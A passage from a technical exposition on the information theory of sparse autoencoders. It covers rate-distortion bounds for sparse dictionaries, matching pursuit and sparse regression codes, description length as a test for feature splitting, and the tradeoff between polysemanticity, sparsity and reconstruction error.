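Let x̂ be the best approximation of x. The encoder first has to send the set of atoms that x̂ uses, which takes log₂(m choose k) bits (648 for the GPT-2 SAE, as before).

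The encoder also has to round the coefficients. Once the receiver knows the atoms, it knows a k-dimensional subspace that contains x̂. Suppose the encoder spends q bits on the position within that subspace, and call the rounded point x̃. Since x̂ is a projection of x, its average squared length is at most dσ². No source is harder to compress than a Gaussian of the same variance, and q bits spread over k Gaussian coordinates cut the squared error by a factor of 2^(2q/k). A good rounding scheme therefore achieves

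E‖x̂ − x̃‖² ≤ dσ² × 2^(−2q/k)

This rounding error lies inside the subspace, while x − x̂ is perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras, the two errors add:

E‖x − x̃‖² = E‖x − x̂‖² + E‖x̂ − x̃‖²

Now x̃ is an ordinary description of x that uses log₂(m choose k) + q bits. The Gaussian rate-distortion function puts its total error at dσ² × 2^(−2(log₂(m choose k) + q)/d) or more. Subtracting the rounding error and dividing by dσ² gives

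D/σ² ≥ 2^(−2(log₂(m choose k) + q)/d) − 2^(−2q/k)

The rounding is only a device of the proof, so the inequality holds for any q, and one can pick the value that makes the right-hand side largest. With a small q the second term is too big for the bound to be of use, and with a large q the first term shrinks. The difference peaks at

q = k/(d−k) × [log₂(m choose k) + (d/2) log₂(d/k)]

and substituting this value yields the bound.

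For d = 768, m = 25,000 and k = 65, q is 186 bits, a little under 3 per coefficient. A description of 648 + 186 = 834 bits leaves at least 22.2% of the variance unexplained. Rounding accounts for at most 1.9 percentage points, so the sparse approximation leaves at least 20.3%. Being free to choose any 65 of the 25,000 atoms can therefore reduce the unexplained share from 91.5% to about 20% at best.

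When the noise has mean zero, Fletcher and colleagues sharpen the rounding step slightly, and their derivation gives 20.7%. The formula printed in the theorem for this case does not match the derivation and would give 26%. The general form allows noise with any mean, so a bias vector does not help an SAE here.

Increasing the number of active atoms lowers the bound much faster than widening the dictionary:

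| Width m | Active atoms k | Least share of white noise left, d = 768 |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 65 | 20.3% |
| 50,000 | 65 | 17.9% |
| 25,000 | 130 | 4.6% |

Doubling the width adds about one bit to each atom's label, or 65 bits in all. Doubling k adds 65 labels, which take about 520 bits, and 65 coefficients.

Fletcher and colleagues prove a second version that replaces log₂(m choose k) with the entropy of the chosen set. If the encoder uses some sets much more often than others, the choice carries less information and the lower bound on the error rises. In the earlier example of uneven firing, the pattern took only 468 bits. A dictionary used this unevenly on white noise would leave at least 29% of the variance unexplained.

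The bound need not be attainable. With m = k there is only one set of atoms, and for k = 65 the formula gives 73%, but the true figure is 91.5%. Fletcher and colleagues used simulations to test how close the bound comes in other cases, with one or two active atoms in 4, 6 and 10 dimensions and one in 100 dimensions. They used random dictionaries and, in the smaller dimensions, dictionaries whose atoms were spread as far apart as possible. The errors stayed above the bound and fell at about the predicted rate as the dictionary grew. Random atoms did nearly as well as carefully spread ones. A similar test with 65 atoms out of 25,000 is impractical, because deciding whether any k atoms can approximate a signal to within a given error is NP-complete, and no efficient general method is known.

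### Describing the error of the error

Jeong and Kim (2009), in *Sparse Linear Representation*, restated the bound for a different unstructured source, a point drawn uniformly from the solid ball of radius 1. The proof takes the same steps, except that they bound this source's rate-distortion function only to within about log₂(πd) bits. This gap is about 11 bits when d = 768, and it becomes negligible as d grows because the total number of bits grows in proportion to d. Their version therefore applies in the limit of large d, whereas the bound from Fletcher and colleagues holds for every d.

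The limit is simplest when k stays fixed. One can then round each of the k coordinates to a grid of 2l + 1 values, which takes k log₂(2l + 1) bits and adds an error of at most k/l². If l grows without limit, but slowly enough that its logarithm is negligible beside d, the rounding costs almost no bits per dimension and adds almost no error. The factors (1 − k/d) and (k/d)^(k/(d−k)) both tend to 1. For a dictionary of m = 2^(dr) atoms, where r is a fixed number of bits per dimension, what remains is

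D ≥ 2^(−2kr)

with D now the share of the squared length left over.

Jeong and Kim then show that a simple procedure reaches this limit. It starts from Aaron Wyner's 1967 lemma about covering a sphere. If r is slightly more than ½ log₂(1/D₁) and d is large enough, some dictionary of 2^(dr) vectors comes within squared distance D₁ of every point on the unit sphere. Given a signal y in the unit ball, the encoder picks the best atom, suitably scaled, and subtracts it from y, leaving an error z₁ with squared length at most D₁.

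This error is a vector in the same space, so the encoder can shrink the whole dictionary to the length of z₁ and use it again. The best atom for z₁ leaves an error z₂ with a squared length of at most D₁². A third atom then describes z₂, and so on. After k rounds, the signal is a sum of k atoms plus a remainder with a squared length of at most D₁ᵏ, which can be made as close to 2^(−2kr) as one likes. This bound holds for every signal in the ball, and the same dictionary works for every k.

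In signal processing, this method is called matching pursuit. Goyal (1998) describes it as a greedy method of successive approximation with an overcomplete set of vectors, which engineers had by then applied to image and video coding. At each step it takes the atom that best matches what is left and never reconsiders earlier choices. Greedy choices can be poor in general, but Jeong and Kim's result gives conditions under which they lose nothing in the limit. These conditions are demanding, since the dictionary must be exponentially large in d and must already represent every signal fairly well with one atom. The SAE encoder described earlier instead computes every latent in one pass, without accounting for what the other latents leave unexplained.

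The construction also gives a short proof that Gaussian noise is successively refinable, a property that Equitz and Cover studied in 1991. A source is successively refinable if a sender can start with a crude description and improve it in stages without wasting any bits. With 1 bit per dimension, a sender can describe white Gaussian noise with an error of 25% of the variance. Using another bit per dimension to describe the error reduces it to 6.25%, the best possible result even for a sender who planned to use 2 bits from the start. In Jeong and Kim's scheme, the errors D₁, D₁², D₁³ and so on lie on the rate-distortion curve at r, 2r, 3r and so on bits per dimension. The scaling factors take up no bits because the receiver can calculate in advance that the atom in round j has the factor D₁^((j−1)/2).

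Oddly, every signal becomes sparse once the dictionary is exponentially large, however small the exponent. Jeong and Kim note that the error would still vanish if k grew as slowly as log log d. If r = 0.25, each atom leaves about 71% of the previous error, so ten atoms leave an error of 3.1% for any signal, whatever its dimension, provided d is large enough for the lemma to apply. But each atom's label takes d/4 bits, so ten labels take 2.5 bits per dimension, exactly what the Gaussian formula requires for an error of 3.1%. For d = 768, the dictionary would need 2¹⁹² atoms, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷.

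Real dictionaries are far from this regime. A width of 25,000 amounts to 0.019 bits per dimension. At that width, with k = 65, the limiting formula predicts that 18% of the variance would remain, which is below the 20.3% minimum proved by Fletcher and colleagues. The formula fails here because it treats the 65 labels as an ordered list and ignores the coefficients. The resulting error is negligible when k is fixed and d is enormous, but not at this size.

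### Random dictionaries of a feasible size

A dictionary can reach the Gaussian limit without being exponentially large if the number of active atoms grows with the dimension. Venkataramanan, Sarkar and Tatikonda (2012), in *Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression*, proved this for sparse regression codes, which Barron and Joseph had invented for sending messages over noisy channels. The dictionary is a matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries, divided into k sections of s columns each. The encoder picks one column from every section. The coefficient for each section is fixed in advance, so the encoder sends only which columns it picked, and the rate is R = k log₂(s)/d bits per dimension.

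The encoder goes through the sections in order. In each one it takes the column that has the largest inner product with the current error, then subtracts that column times its coefficient. Because the columns are random and the encoder has not used them before, their inner products with the error, scaled to length 1, behave like s independent standard Gaussian numbers. The largest of these is about √(2 ln s), and a column has a length of about √d. With the right coefficient, subtracting the column therefore removes a share 2 ln(s)/d of the squared error, and after k sections the share left is

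(1 − 2 ln(s)/d)ᵏ ≈ s^(−2k/d) = 2^(−2R)

This is the Gaussian limit. Like Jeong and Kim's scheme, this one refines the description in stages, but each stage contributes very little. Here s can be a modest power of k, so the whole dictionary grows only as a power of d, while k grows almost in proportion to d. In a companion paper, *The Rate-Distortion Function and Excess-Distortion Exponent of Sparse Regression Codes*, Venkataramanan and Tatikonda (2014) showed that an encoder that searches all combinations for the closest one also reaches the limit at every level of distortion.

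The greedy encoder converges slowly. Getting within a gap γ of the limit requires the number of columns per section to grow roughly like e^(1/γ). In simulations by Venkataramanan and colleagues, with s = k³, the code left 39.7% of the variance unexplained at 0.793 bits per dimension, where the limit is 33.3%. At 2.957 bits it left 3.3%, twice the limit. One of the simulated codes used 46 sections, with about 4.5 million columns in total, for a block of 705 numbers.

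Reeves and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Lossy Compression via Sparse Regression Codes*, give a prediction for finite sizes. With the best choice of coefficients, the share left is

(d/(d + ω²))ᵏ

where ω is the expected value of the largest of s standard Gaussian numbers, or of the largest absolute value if coefficients may also be negative. They prove that the actual error stays close to this prediction. Allowing both signs lets the encoder manage with half as many columns at almost no loss.

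A code of roughly the GPT-2 SAE's dimensions would have 65 sections of 385 signed columns, or 25,025 columns in total. For this code ω is about 3.16 and, by the formula, the code leaves 43% of white noise. The labels and signs take 623 bits, and the Gaussian limit for that many bits is 32%. An encoder free to choose any 65 atoms and adjust their strengths would leave at most 43%. The best dictionary of about 25,000 atoms, with 65 active, therefore leaves somewhere between 20% and 43% of white noise in 768 dimensions.

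Random dictionaries also do no better on structured data, because a dictionary has to fit the data to benefit from its structure. Venkataramanan and colleagues show that their encoder gets close to the same error, σ² × 2^(−2R), for any ergodic source (one whose long-run averages settle to fixed values) with variance σ². When they replaced the Gaussian source with a Laplacian one, which has more values near zero and more extreme values, the error curve barely changed.

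### GPT-2 activations and white noise

GPT-2's activations are clearly not white noise, because the SAE leaves only 7% of their variance unexplained, about a third of the minimum for white noise. It does this even though its latents cannot be negative and its encoder does not search for the best set of atoms, two restrictions that the bound does not assume. To leave only 7% of the variance of white noise, a dictionary of 25,000 atoms would need at least 112 active atoms instead of 65. With 65 active atoms, it would need a width of at least 8 million.

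That is a weak conclusion, because white noise has equal variance in every direction and hardly any real data does. If 93% of the activations' variance lay along 65 principal axes, using the same 65 atoms for every input would leave an error of 7%. A much less uneven spread might also be enough to explain the 7%. If the variance were spread evenly over 470 of the 768 dimensions, with none in the rest, the bound would fall to 6.8%, and a 7% error would no longer rule out Gaussian noise. The bound may not be attainable, though, so it might still be impossible for a dictionary to reach 7% on such noise.

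A smaller complication is that the SAE averages 65 active latents, whereas the theorem allows at most k atoms on every input. An SAE that uses 100 latents on difficult tokens and 40 on easy ones has flexibility that the bound doesn't account for.

A more informative baseline would be the error of a second SAE, trained with the same width, L0 and procedure on Gaussian noise that has the same mean and covariance as the activations. Both SAEs could then benefit from unequal variances or correlated coordinates. This baseline is also fairer than a theoretical minimum, because both SAEs would be limited by the same kind of imperfect encoder.

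If the SAE trained on noise also had an error of about 7%, the low error on GPT-2 would be no evidence of sparse concepts, since the covariance alone would account for it. If its error were much higher, the activations would have to contain something that a Gaussian lacks. That could be sparse concepts, but the difference could also arise because the activations vary more in length than Gaussian vectors do, particularly if the SAE can use more latents on some tokens than on others.

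## Description length as a test for feature splitting

Suppose two SAEs reconstruct the same activations equally well. The first has one latent for words that begin with "P" and separate latents for subjects such as physics and cookery. The second has a latent for each combination, such as "P" words in physics and "P" words in cookery. A "P" word in a physics text activates two latents in the first SAE but only one in the second. Comparing SAEs by error and L0 therefore favors the second, and then still wider ones. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose counting bits instead, because a split that adds no information may take more bits than it saves, depending on how the bits are counted.

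### The shortest description

*The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) dates the MDL principle to an article that Rissanen published in 1978. For example, a record of 1,000 coin tosses might contain 100 heads. A sender who assumes a fair coin needs 1,000 bits to transmit the record. A sender who first states the probability of heads needs about 474 bits, 5 for the probability and 469 for the tosses. A third sender could state a separate probability for each run of 100 tosses. The ten probabilities take about 33 bits, and if the coin never changed, they shorten the record of the tosses by only 6 or 7 bits on average. In that case, the principle selects the model with one probability because it gives the shortest total, even though the model with ten fits the data more closely.

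*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* calls this two-part version crude MDL and explains why practical work needs a refined form. One weakness is that the length of the first message depends on which code for models the statistician chooses.

For SAEs, Ayonrinde and colleagues define the minimum description length as

MDL(ε) = the smallest description length of any SAE whose loss is below ε

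In Rissanen's setup, the sender transmits the data exactly, so the description length includes the bits needed to correct the model's errors. Here the sender is allowed a fixed amount of distortion, and the residual adds no bits. The problem therefore resembles Shannon's R(D), except that the code must come from an SAE and the total description length is a sum over separate latents.

Their procedure has five steps:

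1. Set the tolerance ε.
2. Train SAEs with various widths and values of L0 that meet the tolerance.
3. Round the latents as coarsely as the tolerance allows.
4. Compute the entropy of each rounded latent and add up the results.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

The second step takes a lot of compute because every candidate is a separate SAE. Training does not use the number of bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest adding an entropy term to the training loss, but leave this to future work.

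### Fragments, strokes and whole digits

They applied the procedure to MNIST, using the images of handwritten digits as the SAEs' input. Their SAEs used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per input over a batch but lets the number vary between inputs. Most trained for more than 1,000 passes through the data. The SAEs they compared all had errors close to the tolerance of 0.0150 on test images when each active latent was rounded to about 5 bits.

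Description length was smallest at an intermediate L0. In narrow SAEs with many active latents, it grew linearly with L0 because most of the bits encoded the latents' values. Their atoms looked like small fragments that could belong to many digits, or like the diffuse patterns from principal component analysis. In wide SAEs with few active latents, identifying the active ones took more bits than the low L0 saved, and the atoms looked like nearly complete digits. At the minimum description length, the atoms looked like pen strokes that could each appear in several digits.

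The result is encouraging because strokes are a sensible way to break digits into parts. But it rests on one small dataset, one tolerance and a visual inspection of sample atoms, without ratings from independent judges.

The totals also leave out the decoder. That makes little difference with billions of activations, but MNIST has only 60,000 training images. An atom of 784 weights takes 6,272 bits at 8 bits per weight, so every 1,000 atoms would add about 105 bits to the description of each training image. Including the decoder would add the most bits for wide SAEs and could move the minimum towards narrower ones.

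They also measured the error on test images, which matters because an SAE that stored every training image as an atom could describe any of those images with one latent. That would take only 21 bits, 16 for the index and 5 for the strength, and a description in strokes could hardly be that short. The test error rules this SAE out, because a new digit is unlikely to be close enough to any stored one.

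Ayonrinde and colleagues noticed that description length began to rise at about the width where latents that never fire became more common. They did not test this systematically and caution that it may depend on the dataset.

### Bounces in entropy

A team at Anthropic had already used bits to look for the right dictionary size. Dictionary learning requires the user to choose the number of atoms in advance, and too many atoms may split a true feature into parts. The team's note "Features as the Simplest Factorization" (*Circuits Updates — May 2023*) proposed defining features as whatever gives the simplest factorisation of the activations into a sparse code and a dictionary. To measure simplicity, they sorted the entries of each matrix into a histogram with 100 bins, took −log₂ of each entry's frequency, and added up the results, so the total included the bits for the dictionary as well as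 the code.

They tried this on synthetic data made by randomly projecting sparse vectors into 32 dimensions. They varied the L1 penalty and the dictionary size, and plotted squared error against total information. The curves "bounced" when the dictionary had as many atoms as the data had true factors. Dictionaries of that size gave the best trade-offs between error and information, and their atoms matched the true factors most closely. The team thought such bounces in real data would be significant evidence that real features exist.

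Five months later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the measure had not worked on a real network. They had trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a 512-neuron layer of a small language model. Total information did not generally correlate with sparsity or with how interpretable the latents seemed. An SAE with hundreds of active latents and a low error could have less total information than a sparser SAE with a higher error. They instead used several other signs of quality, including manual inspection and how often the latents fired.

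That comparison mixed SAEs with different errors, whereas Ayonrinde and colleagues hold the error fixed. They also give each latent its own distribution, while the Anthropic note used one histogram for the whole code. In the earlier example of 25,000 latents with uneven firing rates, the firing pattern would take 652 bits with one shared distribution and 468 with separate ones. Ayonrinde and colleagues describe their MNIST minimum as a similar bounce in non-synthetic data. They did not run the procedure on a language model, so it remains unclear whether the changes in method are enough to produce a useful minimum there.

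Bricken and colleagues also came to think that the correct number of features mattered less than it had seemed. Their SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, it had three, one responding mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to base64 that encoded ordinary text. With 16,384 latents, there were many more. They conjecture that true features come in clusters of very similar features, which a small dictionary summarises and a larger dictionary separates.

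The two groups disagree about the "P" latents. Bricken and colleagues found it strange that a small SAE used a single latent for all occurrences of "P", since the network has simpler ways to take account of one token. The many latents in larger SAEs made more sense to them, because "P" has different effects on the neurons and on the network's predictions in different contexts. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite these latents as an example of undesirable splitting. They accept splitting that introduces a new conceptual distinction, but object to splitting that uses up latents without explaining anything more.

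### Two concepts and three latents

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate undesirable feature splitting with a model of two concepts, A and B, each either present or absent. Their directions are v_A and v_B, so the activation is 0, v_A, v_B or v_A + v_B. An unsplit SAE has one latent for each concept, and both fire when both concepts are present. A split SAE has one latent for A without B, one for B without A, and one for the two together, whose atom is v_A + v_B. At most one of these three fires at a time. Both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly.

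An ordinary encoder can compute the split latents. If v_A and v_B are perpendicular and have length 1, and a and b are the activation's components along them, the latents are

ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a + b − 1)

Let q be the probability that both concepts are present. The unsplit SAE has an L0 of P(A) + P(B), and the split one has P(A) + P(B) − q. Splitting therefore lowers L0 whenever the concepts ever occur together. With h for the entropy of a yes-or-no event, as before, the description lengths are

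Unsplit: h(P(A)) + h(P(B))

Split: h(P(A) − q) + h(P(B) − q) + h(q)

Suppose each concept is present on a tenth of inputs. The table compares independent concepts (q = 0.01) with concepts that often occur together (q = 0.05).

| | Independent | Often together |
|---|---|---|
| L0, unsplit | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| L0, split | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Sum of entropies, unsplit | 0.938 bits | 0.938 bits |
| Sum of entropies, split | 0.954 bits | 0.859 bits |
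| Joint entropy, either code | 0.938 bits | 0.848 bits |

The unsplit SAE has the lower sum of entropies if the concepts are independent, and the split SAE does if they often occur together. The two sums are equal when q is about 0.025, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16.

For rarer concepts, the threshold is much lower. When p is small, h(p) is close to p log₂(e/p). Substituting this into the two sums shows that, for rare concepts that seldom coincide, splitting saves bits once

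q > e × P(A) × P(B)

The concepts need only occur together about 2.7 times as often as chance would predict. If each is present on 1% of inputs, a correlation of 0.017 is enough. Many related concepts in ordinary text will easily pass that threshold, so description length penalizes splitting mainly for largely unrelated concepts. The letter "P" and the subject of physics could be such a pair, if "P" is about as common in physics as elsewhere. Even then, the calculation applies only if the network represents "P" in physics as the sum of the two directions. If the network adds something specific to the combination, an unsplit SAE has a larger error, and the comparison at equal error no longer holds.

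The claim that splitting always lowers L0 holds only if each concept is either on or off. If A has strength 1 and B has strength 0.5, no multiple of v_A + v_B equals v_A + 0.5v_B, so the split SAE must either reconstruct the input with some error or activate a second latent. One exact solution is 0.5v_A + 0.5(v_A + v_B), which uses two latents, just as the unsplit code does. If the strengths vary independently, splitting can barely lower L0 without losing some accuracy.

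L1 would still fall. With atoms of length 1, it drops from 1.5 for the unsplit code in this example to about 1.21 for the split code. When both strengths are 1, it drops from 2 to about 1.41. *C²R* (2026) generalises the second case. If one latent replaces two latents with values z₁ and z₂ whose directions are perpendicular, its value is √(z₁² + z₂²), which is less than z₁ + z₂. *C²R* therefore concludes that both L1 and TopK reward splitting and absorption when reconstruction is equally good. It attributes the problem to penalties computed on one input at a time, and proposes an additional penalty that makes the use of latents consistent across the inputs in a batch.

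### The same information in both codes

The last row of the table shows a more basic problem with using bits as a test, which is that splitting does not change Shannon's rate. With either SAE, the receiver can determine exactly which of the four combinations of concepts is present. When the concepts often occur together, the probabilities are 0.85 for neither and 0.05 for each of the other three combinations, which gives an entropy of 0.848 bits. A sender who encodes long sequences of activations can get as close to this figure as desired with either SAE.

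The same holds for any relabelling that the receiver can undo, because a one-to-one relabelling leaves the joint entropy unchanged. In lossy compression, R(D) depends on the information that the reconstruction x̂ carries about x, and latents do not appear in its formula. Two SAEs that always produce the same x̂ therefore have the same rate and distortion, whatever their latents mean.

Both codes have the same joint entropy, so the preference for one must come from adding up the latents' entropies separately. When the concepts are correlated, the unsplit sum exceeds the joint entropy by 0.090 bits, which is the mutual information between the two latents, while the split sum exceeds it by only 0.012 bits. When the concepts are independent, the unsplit sum equals the joint entropy, while the split sum exceeds it by 0.016 bits because one split latent firing rules out the others. In this model,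 the description-length test therefore always favors the code whose latents are closest to being statistically independent.

Ayonrinde and colleagues justify the separate sums by independent additivity, their requirement that the explanations of single latents add up to the explanation of the whole code. Explanations that are vectors add in the usual way, while those that are words join into a phrase, such as "big blue ball". A linear decoder meets the requirement because each latent contributes its own atom regardless of the others. A researcher can then change one latent and know the effect on the reconstruction without studying the rest. Ayonrinde and colleagues infer that the description length of the whole code should also be the sum of the latents' description lengths.

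That inference needs a further premise, because additivity in this sense is a property of the decoder, while the excess in the sum depends on how often latents fire together. A sender could compress all the latents jointly, and the receiver could decompress them and then interpret them one at a time. The explanation would take 0.848 bits and be just as additive.

The sum makes more sense as a measure of the reader's task. It is the average surprise, in bits, of someone who knows how often each latent fires but not which latents fire together. People who look through thousands of latents one by one may be in roughly that position. Experiments with readers, not Shannon's theory, would have to show whether they find latents easier to understand when this number is low.

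The ranking reverses if the reader of the unsplit code also knows that B is present on half of the inputs with A and on 5.6% of those without it. B then adds only its entropy given A, so the total falls to 0.848 bits, below the split code's 0.859. As with the crude version of MDL, the outcome depends on the choice of code.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls sparsity a measure of parsimony and description length a measure of conciseness. It claims that replacing sparsity with description length solves three problems: undesired feature splitting, the choice of width, and the lack of a unique explanation. The two-concept model supports only a weaker claim about splitting, because whether description length favors splitting depends on the correlation between the concepts and on what the reader knows.

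*Standard SAEs might be incoherent* points out that different explanations of the same activations can have equal L0 and equal error, and gives an example from Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. It suggests choosing between them by description length. This will settle many ties, but two codes can also have equal description lengths, as the split and unsplit codes do at a correlation of 0.16. *Evaluating Explanations* also leaves open how to ensure that the latents causally affect the network's behaviour.

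### Animals and birds

Ayonrinde and colleagues allow one kind of dependence between latents, a tree of parents and children, which they illustrate with "animal" and "bird". A conventional SAE can reach a low L0 by using one latent for birds and another for all other animals, so that the two never fire together. They compare this flat code with a nested one, in which the sender first signals whether there is an animal and then, only if there is one, whether it is a bird.

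With A for animal and B for bird, the description lengths are

Flat: h(P(B)) + h(P(A) − P(B))

Nested: h(P(A)) + P(A) × h(P(B | A))

By the chain rule, the joint entropy of two variables is the entropy of one plus the entropy that remains in the other once the first is known. The nested total equals this sum. If there is no animal, there can be no bird, so no entropy remains. With probability P(A) there is an animal, and the remaining entropy is h(P(B | A)). The nested code therefore reaches the joint entropy, and a sum over separate latents can never be lower.

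Suppose animals are present on 10% of inputs and birds on 2%. One option is an ordinary SAE with overlapping latents for "animal" and "bird", where the sender does not use the fact that every bird is an animal.

| Code | L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird", counted separately | 0.12 | 0.610 |
| "Other animal" and "bird", counted separately | 0.10 | 0.544 |
| "Animal", then "bird" if there is an animal | 0.12 | 0.541 |

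The L0 of the nested code is P(A) + P(B), because the bird latent fires on 2% of all inputs. Ayonrinde and colleagues give it as P(A) + P(B | A), which would be 0.30 here. This mistake does not affect their conclusion that the nested code has a higher L0 and a shorter description than the flat one.

Those two differ by only about 0.002 bits, however, or less than half a percent. The gap between the overlapping latents and the flat code is much larger. Whenever animals are present on less than half of inputs, a latent for "other animal" has lower entropy than one for "animal". Description length and L0 therefore both favor the flat code for an SAE without a built-in hierarchy.

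That code is the earlier example of feature absorption. *Feature Hedging* describes the same arrangement in SAEs wide enough to have a latent for each of two hierarchical concepts, whereas narrower SAEs mix the concepts in one latent. Counting bits for each latent separately does not prevent absorption. The nested code saves bits only if the sender and receiver both know which latents are children of which. Listing a parent for each of 25,000 latents would take about 365,000 bits, a negligible amount compared with the decoder's 153.6 million. Finding the right tree is harder, and Ayonrinde and colleagues propose hierarchical SAEs but do not train one.

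### Blocks of latents

Fel and colleagues group atoms into blocks to exploit a different kind of dependence. They compared the description lengths of blocks and single atoms on activations from DINOv3. They could not use reconstruction error to choose between the two, because it kept falling as they widened the dictionary, let more blocks fire or made the blocks larger. At a distortion of 20% of the variance, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single atoms at every width and sparsity they tried, and blocks of two to four atoms gave the shortest. Even blocks of 16 atoms used only about three dimensions on average.

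Blocks also address the splitting of continuous features, which does not arise with yes-or-no concepts. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has neurons that respond to curves, each over a limited range of orientations. SAE latents cover the orientations more completely but still divide them into slices, with one latent for each. A single block stayed active for curves of every orientation, and the values inside it indicated the orientation. Minimizing L0 does not favor this arrangement, because a slice needs one active latent and a position on a circle needs at least two numbers.

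The objection about separate counting applies here too. In the earlier example of 48 active atoms, if an ordinary SAE's latents always fired in fixed groups of three, the formula would still give 497 bits to identify them, although a receiver who knew the groups would need only 164. Some of the advantage of blocks may therefore come from telling the receiver about regularities that the SAE's code also contains.

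A test on synthetic data avoids this difficulty because it does not count bits. Fel and colleagues added together points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres, and measured how much of each shape's variance the best-matching block or latent recovered. Blocks recovered between 93% and 97%, close to the achievable 99%, while the latents of a TopK SAE recovered about 53%. However, the data were sums of low-dimensional shapes, which is the structure blocks assume.

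## How co-occurring concepts lead to mixed latents

Splitting and absorption let an SAE reconstruct activations just as well with a lower L0. An SAE can also lower its error by mixing concepts in one latent when it has too few latents to represent each concept separately, or can activate too few at once. Mencattini and colleagues treat both cases as one trade-off by adding a measure of mixing to rate and distortion. They ask how much rate or distortion must increase to keep an SAE's latents monosemantic.

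### A third quantity

Their model is a result about image compression, where a picture can have a low squared error and still look wrong to a viewer. Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, added a second constraint to Shannon's problem:

R(D, P) = min I(X; X̂), with E[ρ(X, X̂)] ≤ D and d(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P

Here d measures how far the distribution of reconstructions departs from the distribution of real signals. Suppose a coin lands heads 10% of the time and the sender transmits nothing. The decoder makes the fewest errors by always answering tails, which is wrong on 10% of flips, but its output then contains no heads and doesn't match the coin's statistics. To match them, the decoder has to answer heads at random 10% of the time, which makes it wrong on 18% of flips. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes this as a tension between reproducing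 each signal faithfully and matching the statistics of the source.

Blau and Michaeli prove that, under mild conditions, requiring the output to have the same distribution as the source raises the rate needed for some levels of distortion. At zero bits, the best decoder returns only values with the lowest average distortion. Unless every possible signal has that property, the output's distribution cannot match the source's, so the curve for a perfect match lies strictly above Shannon's curve somewhere. They also prove that, under squared error, a perfect match never requires more than twice the distortion at the same rate. The decoder can replace its best estimate with a random draw from the signals consistent with that estimate. The original and the draw then vary independently around the same point, so the average squared distance between them is twice the original error.

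For SAEs, Mencattini and colleagues replace perceptual quality with polysemanticity. Measuring it requires knowing the true concepts, so they assume a simple source. There are n concepts with directions v₁, …, vₙ, which are perpendicular and have length 1. Each concept is either present or absent, and the activation x is the sum of the directions of those present. The polysemanticity of an SAE θ is then

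poly(θ) = average over atoms a of [1 − max over ℓ of cos²(a, v_ℓ)]

An atom aligned with one concept scores 0, and an equal mixture of two scores 0.5. An atom with a quarter as much of a second concept as of its main one scores only 0.06, so the score is not very sensitive to slight mixing. It also does not measure redundancy, so an SAE whose atoms were all copies of one concept would score 0.

With L0 as the rate and squared error as the distortion, the rate-distortion-polysemanticity function is

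R*(D₀, P₀) = lowest rate(θ), over all SAEs θ in a given class with error(θ) ≤ D₀ and poly(θ) ≤ P₀

The perceptual constraint depends only on the decoder's outputs, so it is the same for two SAEs with identical outputs, even though their dictionaries can give them different polysemanticity scores.

### Why a stricter limit never helps

The most general theorem in Mencattini and colleagues states that R*(D₀, P₀) never falls when P₀ is tightened. Take two limits P₁ ≤ P₂. Every SAE that satisfies the stricter limit also satisfies the looser one:

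{θ : error(θ) ≤ D₀, poly(θ) ≤ P₁} ⊆ {θ : error(θ) ≤ D₀, poly(θ) ≤ P₂}

The lowest rate in the larger set cannot exceed the lowest rate in the smaller set, so R*(D₀, P₂) ≤ R*(D₀, P₁). Swapping rate and error in the same argument shows that the lowest error at a fixed rate also never falls when moving from the larger set to the smaller one.

This proof doesn't assume that concepts are perpendicular or anything else about the data. The only fact about polysemanticity it uses is that each SAE has a score, so the theorem would hold equally for any other number computed from the SAE, even one unrelated to polysemanticity.

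The theorem gives only a weak inequality, so requiring monosemanticity may not worsen sparsity or reconstruction at all. Suppose that no two concepts occur together and that the SAE has a latent for each. The SAE can then reconstruct perfectly with one active latent whenever a concept is present, and no SAE without biases can reconstruct a nonzero activation with fewer. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no tradeoff for some data, although they also summarise the theorem by saying that tighter monosemanticity is "never a free lunch". Blau and Michaeli needed a separate argument to show that their curve actually rises. Showing the same for SAEs requires a more specific model of the data.

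The theorem also compares only the best SAEs in a class. A trained SAE that falls short of the best could improve in rate, error and polysemanticity at once. This matters because Mencattini and colleagues apply the theorem to real SAEs to test whether interpretability metrics track polysemanticity.

### Each active latent removes one unit of error

The cost can be calculated for the simple source if atoms are restricted to sums of whole concepts. Let S be the set of concepts present in an input. A monosemantic SAE reconstructs some subset Ŝ of S, with one active latent for each concept in it. (Firing for an absent concept, or firing two latents for the same concept, only adds to the rate and the error, so the best SAEs do neither.) The concepts left out are perpendicular and have length 1, so the squared error is |S| − |Ŝ|. The number of active latents is |Ŝ|. Adding the two and averaging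 over inputs gives

D + R = average number of concepts present

Every monosemantic SAE satisfies this equation, whatever its width. It can lower its error only by raising its rate by the same amount, so it can't lower the sum of the two.

A monosemantic SAE can trade rate for error only in steps. Suppose three concepts are present on 30%, 20% and 10% of inputs, and an SAE has two latents, each of which fires whenever its concept is present. Representing the two most common concepts gives a rate of 0.5 and an error of 0.1, the lowest error possible for a monosemantic SAE of this width. The next option is to represent the 10% concept instead of the 20% one, which gives a rate of 0.4 and an error of 0.2. Raising the permitted error from 0.1 to 0.15 therefore does not lower the rate, and a plot of the lowest rate against the permitted error is a staircase. Shannon's curve has no steps because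 a sender can alternate between two codes and so average their rates and errors.

A polysemantic SAE can get below the monosemantic total because one active latent can remove two units of error. In the earlier example of two concepts that often occur together, the split code had an L0 of only 0.15, against 0.20 for the monosemantic one. Mencattini and colleagues call this difference a rate tax. Their theorem covers any rate limit r at which only polysemantic SAEs reach the lowest error. If δ is the largest error of any monosemantic SAE that does at least as well, then every such SAE has

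R ≥ (average number of concepts present) − δ > r

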